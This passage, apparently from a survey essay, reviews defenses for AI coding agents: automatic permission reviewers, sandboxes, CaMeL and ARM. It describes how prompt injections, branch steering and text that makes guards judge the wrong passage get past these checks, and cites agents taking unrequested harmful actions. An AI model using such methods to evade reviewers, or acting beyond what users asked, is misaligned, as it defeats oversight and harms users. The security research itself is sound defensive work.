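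The report helps the reviewer distinguish dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Wu and colleagues gave each of the 102 dangerous tasks a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, their reviewer read the whole conversation and still blocked 61.8% of the twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This supports the laboratories' view that developers can keep improving an imperfect reviewer, but it isn't evidence about attackers who adapt, for example by writing a tool that behaves well when it detects the test run. Wu and colleagues leave those attacks to future work.

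### Comparing the reviewer with people

The figures so far don't measure how well people would have done on the same commands. Anthropic published a direct comparison in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

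The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode had allowed. Requiring the tester's approval as well would therefore have stopped about 5% of the commands that got past auto mode. A tired human adds very little protection as a second approver, the role Saltzer and Schroeder describe as holding a second key.

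An automatic reviewer may encourage people to let agents do more, which creates more opportunities for harm. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption and that the business users who adopt it produce about 25% more code changes. But the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, so on these figures dangerous commands would have to become about eight times as common to cancel out the benefit.

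The experiment probably overstates auto mode's advantage somewhat. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a developer working on a live database might be more careful. A clearly dangerous command swapped in at random is also a fairly easy case for a classifier that compares commands with the user's request. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this test. Still, the gap is large enough that auto mode would probably do better for ordinary users despite these limitations. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepted the comparison with constant human approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

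Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as harmful as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flag one mode's sessions more readily than the other's.

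### Tests with deliberate attacks

Neither comparison involved someone trying to defeat the classifier. To test this, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. The attacks covered general failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that the campaign also used fixed benchmarks and dynamic testing.

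Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

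The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. The 7% figure is less informative because it also includes attacks that Apollo had shared. As far as Anthropic's account shows, Apollo wrote none of the unseen attacks in response to the stronger classifier, so the second round doesn't measure how quickly adaptive attackers would regain their earlier success rate.

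Apollo Research drew several lessons for developers of such reviewers. One is that objecting as soon as the agent introduces a risky change causes needless blocks, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. Another is that extra context helps the reviewer judge but also slows it down and exposes it to injected text.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. For these actions, the classifier no longer has to make the judgment about consent that caused most of the misses in March. It still has to recognise that a command belongs in the category.

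Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, hidden from Anthropic, in which outside content is meant to get the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

That is an impressive result for the whole system, but we can learn little from it about the reviewer. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test shows that those attacks rarely worked on newer models, which is a weaker finding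 than showing that the newer models resist attacks aimed directly at them.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose harmful step looks like routine setup. The hidden-tool tasks that Wu and colleagues ran two months later gave that doubt some support.

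### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer for Codex in April 2026. The main difference from auto mode is that review begins at the limits of a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands inside the sandbox without asking permission, but it has no network access. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for permission, and with Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers in place of the user.

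Few actions therefore reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

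The reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look at files to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier to keep out attackers' text, whereas OpenAI accepts that exposure to give its reviewer more information.

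When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve a specific refused action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

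In OpenAI's own evaluations, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Treating the remaining 0.9% as a false alarm rate assumes the users were right. OpenAI itself argues that users often approve commands without understanding them, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Trębacz and colleagues report the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous actions it correctly refused. Recall was 90.3% for synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that try to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say that most of the extra misses weren't serious and that they often agreed with the reviewer's judgment.

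These miss rates are lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions, where the limits of the user's consent tend to be less clear.

The Trajectory Labs test does include a direct comparison, although Anthropic commissioned it and the attackers had prepared their attacks on a Claude model. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. This is a clearer sign that protection at the time of action can help, because attacks on the unprotected model succeeded often enough to leave room for improvement. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for as much of the improvement as the reviewer does. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

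Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The researchers are fixing those cases but don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that hides its intentions, since that model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

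### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past it in three or four of five runs, depending on the version of the attack. He cautioned that the samples were small. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, explains that each step looked reasonable on its own and that the harm came from the combination.

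Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that this wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent never followed an attacker's instructions. That helps explain how the attack could work so soon after 720 injection attempts had failed. In a few runs, the agent noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A false alarm usually means the agent has to try again, but here it kept the agent from stopping the malicious program.

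According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. It replied that auto mode is a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and that a classifier can't be expected to catch determined attacks built from harmless-looking steps. It said the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control over outgoing network traffic. Rehberger thought this reply was hard to reconcile with the publicity given to the zero result. Crosley considers the reply honest and objects only to presenting the zero as a property of the product.

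Anthropic tightened auto mode the following week. Auto mode stopped automatically approving several kinds of action, including fetching cloud credentials and evading network limits, unless the user has marked them as expected. Anthropic also added a prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley points out that the release notes don't claim either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

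The reply matches Anthropic's earlier statements in its account of containment that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and that protection at the level of the model isn't enough on its own. But the same account describes auto mode as a way to compensate where isolation isn't available. Codex users who turn on Auto-review keep their sandbox by default. A Claude Code user who relies on auto mode because a sandbox is too much trouble lacks the boundary that Anthropic recommends, so the classifier may be the last check before a command runs.

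## The case for enforcement outside the model

People who hold the third position don't think a language model that reads attacker-influenced text should be the final check on any action. They want ordinary code to enforce permissions, because text on a web page can't change how that code works.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on the history of SQL injection. Developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a database command before the user's input goes in, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the paper concludes that the separation has to happen outside the model. An attacker can also inject instructions into a second model acting as reviewer.

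Prompt injections are more likely to get past a model's own resistance when the attacker can try repeatedly. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Newer Claude models resist far better, but a low success rate doesn't limit what a successful attack can do. Enforcement outside the model can limit this even if the attacker controls the model completely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly backdoored model, which still can't send a secret over a network path that the operating system doesn't provide.

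### Security principles applied to agents

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should build agents on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, and they sketch a design called AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services directly. For each task, the software creates a temporary agent, gives it only the data the task needs, and discards it afterwards. Limiting the data applies least privilege, and discarding the agent removes any instructions injected into it. For complete mediation, a filter with fixed rules checks every message between the temporary agent and the outside world.

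Narisetty and colleagues add a rule from Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes untrustworthy itself and may no longer authorise important actions. An agent that had read the attacker's page could still write a summary but couldn't run a shell command on its own authority. Applied to a whole agent, this rule would stop a lot of ordinary work, because agents constantly read untrusted text. CaMeL and ARM are attempts to apply it more selectively.

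### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while a second model, without tools, reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system, which work in this order:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fixes which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
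2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. That model can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a short Python function called a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

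For a request to summarise a web page, the program might look like this:

```
page = fetch(address)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The attacker's text on the page can't add a command that copies the password file, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the page. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The text may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a bad summary.

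A fixed plan doesn't stop the attacker from changing the data that goes into it. Suppose the user also wants to email the summary to the page's author. The program now includes a step that sends an email to an address taken from the page, so the attacker can supply their own. The labels are meant for cases like this, since they allow a policy that accepts only recipients named by the user. That policy would block the email, but it would also do so if the address were genuine.

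### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of them under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

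Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with CaMeL's policies switched off and on. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column counts only completed ones.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
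| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, while the fixed plan had already stopped nearly all the attacks without them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would normally never contain. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, however, so these results don't show that the policies are unnecessary. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to corrupt the data in the plan, which the policies protect.

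In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file. This removed the protection the plan was meant to provide, and the attacker's text controlled the agent's actions.

Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. A value determined by untrusted data can keep a trusted label, and an untrusted value can count as trusted after it is inserted into a longer string. These mistakes matter because the policies depend only on the labels.

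### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a main agent delegated work to two others. All three ran CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and the main agent included the resulting summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

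Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

### ARM, a proxy in front of every tool

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around a planner and an interpreter. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and places a proxy, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), between it and its tools. ARM receives every tool call, decides whether to forward it, and records what comes back.

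ARM blocks any tool call that fails one of four layers of checks. The first enforces fixed limits, such as blocking protected file paths and text that looks like a password or access key. The second checks where the call's data came from. The third derives restrictions from the tool's declared inputs, such as a length limit on free-text fields that an attacker could use to smuggle data out. The fourth applies the operator's own rules.

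The second layer uses a graph that connects each call to the data that went into it, including data that arrived through earlier calls. If $A(c)$ is the set of data items behind a call $c$, and $\tau(u)$ is the trust level of item $u$, the call's trust level is

$$T(c) = \min_{u \in A(c)} \tau(u).$$

One untrusted item anywhere in a call's history makes the call untrusted. By default, ARM blocks calls with a lower trust level than a trusted tool's output.

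In the running example, ARM marks the web page as untrusted when the agent fetches it. The agent then proposes the command that copies the password file. If the graph links the command to the page, ARM blocks it without judging whether the command is harmful. The same rule would also block a harmless command that the agent took from a page of installation instructions.

ARM also records its own refusals, because they can leak information. An agent that can't read a file may still learn that the file exists, and an attacker can have the agent send that fact elsewhere. ARM therefore links each refusal to the agent's next call and blocks that call too. Taken literally, this rule could freeze a session, because each blocked call is itself a refusal and would cause the next call to be blocked. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will stop some harmless calls and miss leaks that happen later, but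 doesn't measure how often.

Chinaei argues that ARM meets all three of Anderson's requirements:

- For complete mediation, ARM is the only route between the agent and the tool server, so every call reaches the checks.
- For tamper resistance, ARM runs in a separate process, and the agent can't change the rules, the permissions or the graph.
- For verifiability, the four layers follow deterministic rules that an analyst can test one at a time. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, far smaller than the operating system that Anderson considered too large to verify.

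The first claim depends on the operator routing every tool through the proxy, which Chinaei calls an operational assumption that code alone can't guarantee. If the agent has a built-in shell that doesn't use the proxy, commands run in that shell bypass ARM.

External enforcement also has a weak point if tamper resistance includes preventing attackers from steering the decision. An attacker can't get a call past ARM just by rewording the page, but the verdict depends on correct trust labels and a complete graph. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor limited to tool inputs and outputs can't observe how a model turned untrusted text into an argument for its next call. If the graph lacks that link, the call looks more trustworthy than it is.

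Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. It blocked all three, and the checks took less than a millisecond. A simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. This shows that the graph adds some protection, but Chinaei designed each attack to require one of the graph's features and ran no standard benchmark.

### Lost usefulness

Systems like these stop agents from doing a lot of legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent can't know all the steps in advance. For example, a shop's checkout page may have an instruction to log in first, which the agent should follow even though it comes from a web page. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

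CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. The researchers also tested Progent, which lets the agent choose its next step and checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Progent reduced task completion from 53% without a defense to 7% with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 52% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

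One reply is that a planner can prepare for much of what the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears, so a typical plan has about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On the same tasks, a single attempt succeeded 28% of the time, which is closer to what a user would experience.

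Better models also lose less task success under external enforcement. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success on industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures still came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

Garby and colleagues instead let the planner make exceptions. Before reading anything untrusted, their agent can mark a particular piece of data as trusted for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on, twice CaMeL's rate with policies enabled. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across the three models tested. This is the best evidence that strict enforcement needn't halve the agent's usefulness, but it covers only one kind of work, and an attacker might exploit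 each exception.

### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide what the code should enforce. Zhang, Su and colleagues consider this a central difficulty, because agents work in many fields with different rules about sensitive data, and people switch off security measures that get in their way. Foerster and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues both ran CaMeL without any policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible policies, and the choice would have affected their results.

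Even policies written for a specific benchmark block harmless work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, and both systems blocked 17 of them. CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, which makes ordinary rules like "close every incident ticket you open" awkward to express. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before it runs. In a test built around rules whose violations the researchers expected CaMeL to miss, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one.

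The labels that mark data as trusted can also be wrong. If a user pastes in text from a stranger, the system will treat it as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues note that Microsoft's FIDES, a deployed system, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Developers can have a language model set the agent's permissions, as Progent does. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when the agent had many tools, and that its mistakes built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost everything useful. AgentSandbox automates part of the work by adjusting its data-sharing policies based on how past tasks turned out. These approaches save work, but they involve a model in deciding what to permit, which enforcement outside the model is meant to avoid.

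### Commands with unclear effects

Enforcing a policy on an action requires knowing what the action does. Foerster and colleagues contrast a tool for sending email, which has a clearly labelled recipient, with a mouse click at a given position on the screen. The same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position. They consider ordinary policies hard to apply to such actions.

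Shell commands are hard to judge in advance for a similar reason. ARM can detect a protected path when it appears as a file argument, but not when a script computes the path as it runs.

The usual response is to limit what any command can reach, so that nobody has to predict its effects. If a sandbox hides the password file and cuts off the network, the command in the running example fails however the attacker writes it. This works well for tasks that stay inside the sandbox, as most of OpenAI's Codex actions did. But an agent whose job includes uploading files still needs someone or something to decide which uploads are acceptable.

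### Harm that the policy permits

An attacker can also cause harm using only actions that the plan already allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that use false data, rather than new instructions, to make the agent take the branch of its plan that the attacker prefers. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. Because the plan included handling cookie banners, the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Extra checks, including a second model that examined the screen, didn't reliably stop such attacks.

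The two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent were also of this kind. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked. Blocking all payments based on files would prevent these attacks, but it would also stop the agent from doing the task.

In the web page example, CaMeL protects the passwords but not the summary. The attacker could use the summary to tell the user that their account is at risk and that they should visit a certain site. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text.

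Supporters of outside enforcement accept these limits but argue that it leaves the attacker far fewer options. A false cookie banner can redirect a browsing agent, but it can't make the agent email the user's files if the plan has no step for sending email. The protection is stronger when the request is narrow, because the plan then allows fewer actions. A request like "do whatever this document says" gives the document's author most of the user's authority.

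### The first adaptive tests

Narisetty and colleagues support this position but think its defenders have been too confident. They call defenses that work on or inside the model "in-band" and those that control actions from outside it "out-of-band". In-band defenses looked strong on fixed benchmarks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly tested out-of-band defenses on fixed benchmarks too. The main exception they found was Progent, whose developers had tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

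The proposed protocol assumes an attacker who knows the policy and can optimise the injected text against it. The attacker may also try to disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, or learn secrets from the system's refusals. Besides attack success, testers should record how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down.

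Their first test covered a small part of this, running Progent on three AgentDojo suites with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the writer of Progent's rules. Progent can update its rules as the agent reads new data, so the adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs.

| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
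|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. The share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

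This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a capable attacker. The attacker knew the defense but used a single handwritten template and didn't revise it after failures. The researchers suspect that making the action sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse on Slack. They work for a company building security tools of this type, though they are open about the test's limits and name stronger attacks as the next step.

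Other researchers have since run tests closer to the protocol's requirements. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites an injection, given only whether earlier versions succeeded. Five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent.

In October 2026, *Only What You've Signed up For* reported adaptive tests of CoDA, which uses a policy for each task to restrict what an agent can do. With ideal policies, no attack succeeded in any of four suites, although the same attacker defeated the undefended agents. When a language model selected the policies, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none in the other suites. The successful attacks therefore depended on the model's choice of policy rather than a failure in the code that enforced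 it.

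## Whether an attacker can influence the reviewer

An attacker can defeat a reviewer by changing its code, its prompt, its weights or the setting that switches it on. A coding agent with permission to edit its own configuration file could do this for the attacker. Developers can prevent it by running the reviewer in a separate process, or on the provider's servers, where the agent can't write to the reviewer's files.

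Isolation doesn't stop an attacker from steering the verdict through the text the reviewer has to read. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, digital signatures and encryption don't help either. These measures show that a text arrived unaltered from its author, but here the author is the attacker.

### How easily text steers a judge

Li, Xu and colleagues built RobustJudge, a test suite for language models that grade other models' answers. The attacker could change only the submitted answer. The researchers tried 15 attacks and 8 defenses on 13 models. These judges either scored an answer from 1 to 10 or chose between a poor answer and a good one. The most effective attack combined several simple tricks and needed no feedback from the judge. On translation tasks, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges gave scores and 51.1% when they chose between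 two answers.

The first figure makes the attacks sound more effective than they were. An attack on a score counted as successful if the score rose by any amount that a change in quality didn't explain. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time, but they raised its scores by only about 1.2 points on average. The second figure is more relevant to a gate, because the judge had to make a decision. A judge that picked at random would be wrong half the time, so the attack made these comparisons about as unreliable as guessing.

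The results also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. Under one attack, Mistral 7B failed to choose the better answer 37.5% of the time with one widely used prompt and 96.3% of the time with another. With a prompt the researchers optimized for robustness, it failed 14.2% of the time. A test of a reviewer therefore applies only to the exact prompt the developer used. Models with stronger reasoning weren't consistently harder to fool, and no defense was best at both stopping attacks and preserving normal judgments.

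Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew which defense was in place. They did attack a commercial judging service from Alibaba, which resisted attacks carried over from other models. They eventually got the service to give one flawed answer higher scores by tailoring the attack to it. This single case shows that such an attack can work, but not how often.

### Guards that judge the wrong text

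*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studies guards, which are small classifiers that developers place in front of chatbots and agent tools to spot harm. An attacker can submit text that gets a guard to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request next to it, so the request goes through unchanged.

The guard's verdict may be reasonable for the passage it judged. When Kanwat replaced the harmless passage with a plainly harmful one, the guard blocked the submission again. Telling the guard to disregard the request never worked as an attack. A common defense, warning the guard to ignore instructions in the submitted text, failed because the successful attack doesn't rely on instructions.

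The attack got all 75 harmful requests past Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral AI. Kanwat then tested many variants on five guards. Under the variant that worked best against it, each guard passed at least 93% of the harmful items it would otherwise have flagged, although other weaknesses explained part of the result on some guards.

Kanwat's defense retrains the guard so that adding harmless text can't lower the score it should give. Let $f_0(t)$ be the original guard's harm score for a text $t$. For content $c$ made up of parts $s$, the retrained guard learns to give the score

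$$\max\Big(f_0(c),\ \max_{s} f_0(s)\Big).$$

The content as a whole should therefore score at least as high as its most harmful part. After Shieldstral was trained on 16,250 examples, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, measured on kinds of attack absent from the training data. Kanwat also tried surrounding the content with special markers that submitted text can't reproduce. The markers didn't help the original guard and made less than one percentage point of difference to the trained one.

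The training had little effect on Shieldstral's performance when there was no attack. It caught about 47% of harmful items both before and after training. The attack success rates leave out the other 53%, since those get through without an attack. On Llama Guard 3, the same training cut attack success from 82% to 2.5%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on harmless text that resembled an attack from 2.4% to 22.5%.

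Kanwat then tested attackers who adapted to the defense. The table shows how many of 50 harmful requests each method got past Shieldstral.

| Method | Original guard | Trained guard | Trained guard with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a fixed list of attack forms | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Search guided by the guard's score | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| The same search, using only ordinary harmless text | 35 | 26 | Not tested |

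The guided search had up to 300 tries per request and kept whatever lowered the guard's score. Most of its successes used arrangements of text that were rare in the training data. For 26 of the 47 requests it got past the guard, ordinary harmless text also worked, so about half of the remaining weakness does not come from the guard judging the wrong passage. A gradient-based attack, which needs the guard's weights, succeeded on all 20 requests Kanwat tried.

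The trained guard therefore looks about 99% secure or about 6% secure, depending on how the attacker works. A developer can make attacks less likely to succeed by keeping the guard's scores and weights secret. An attacker who sees only pass-or-block responses can still work through the fixed list, but that method succeeded on just 4 requests. Secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from practicing on a similar guard, however. These tests used few requests and mostly a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Kanwat recommends the training but advises developers never to act on the guard's verdict alone.

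### Hiding the untrusted text

A developer can avoid these direct attacks by not showing the attacker's text to the reviewer, as auto mode does when it withholds tool results. Let $u$ be the user's request and $x$ the untrusted content, such as the web page. The generator $G$ reads both and proposes an action $a$. The reviewer $R$ sees only the request and the action, and returns a verdict $v$:

$$a = G(u, x), \qquad v = R(u, a).$$

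The reviewer doesn't see the page, so an attacker can't use text there to instruct or distract it directly. The attacker can influence the reviewer only through an action that the generator writes, and that action must still do the harm. If the action is a short tool call, it has little room for persuasive text.

However, substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$v = R(u, G(u, x)).$$

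The verdict still depends on $x$. The attacker now needs content that leads the generator to propose a harmful action that the reviewer will approve for this request. The generator might copy some of the attacker's words into the action, for example in the body of a message, which partly reopens the direct channel. Brown, Lin and colleagues' attack on Vicuna reached the reviewer in much the same way, through the generator's reply.

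The action might also look authorised without containing any message to the reviewer. If the user asked the agent to follow the page's installation instructions, a command to install the attacker's software looks like what they wanted, whereas sending out a password file doesn't fit a request for a summary. As in Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool tasks, the reviewer can't recognise the harm from the request and the command alone.

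*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on simulated payments. An agent proposed to pay a supplier, and several reviewers each compared the payment with one record: the invoice email, the company's own vendor file or the supplier's website. Every reviewer also read a note from the agent justifying the payment.

Instructions planted in that note got many of the smaller models to block correct payments. When Zanolini hid the note from the reviewers, the false alarm rate under each of these attacks returned to within five percentage points of its level without an attack.

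Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored every planted instruction carried over from the attacks on smaller models, but they approved fraudulent payments when the record they were checking contained the attacker's account details. Across 2,040 verdicts, they were wrong whenever someone had forged the record they read, and only then. Resisting persuasion therefore isn't enough, since a reviewer can reason correctly from false facts. Zanolini also had another model rewrite messages specifically to fool Opus, and none of the 640 resulting verdicts was wrong. This is good evidence that recent models resist persuasion, although the search was small and cost about $76.

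Hiding the records wouldn't have solved this problem, because the user's request named the supplier but not the account number. A reviewer given only the request and the payment couldn't have distinguished a correct payment from a fraudulent one.

### Leniency towards its own output

Self-review has a further problem if a model judges its own actions too generously. The effect is clearest when the review takes place in the same conversation as the action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions. In some tests, the model rated an action right after producing it or in its next turn. In others, it saw the same action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message.

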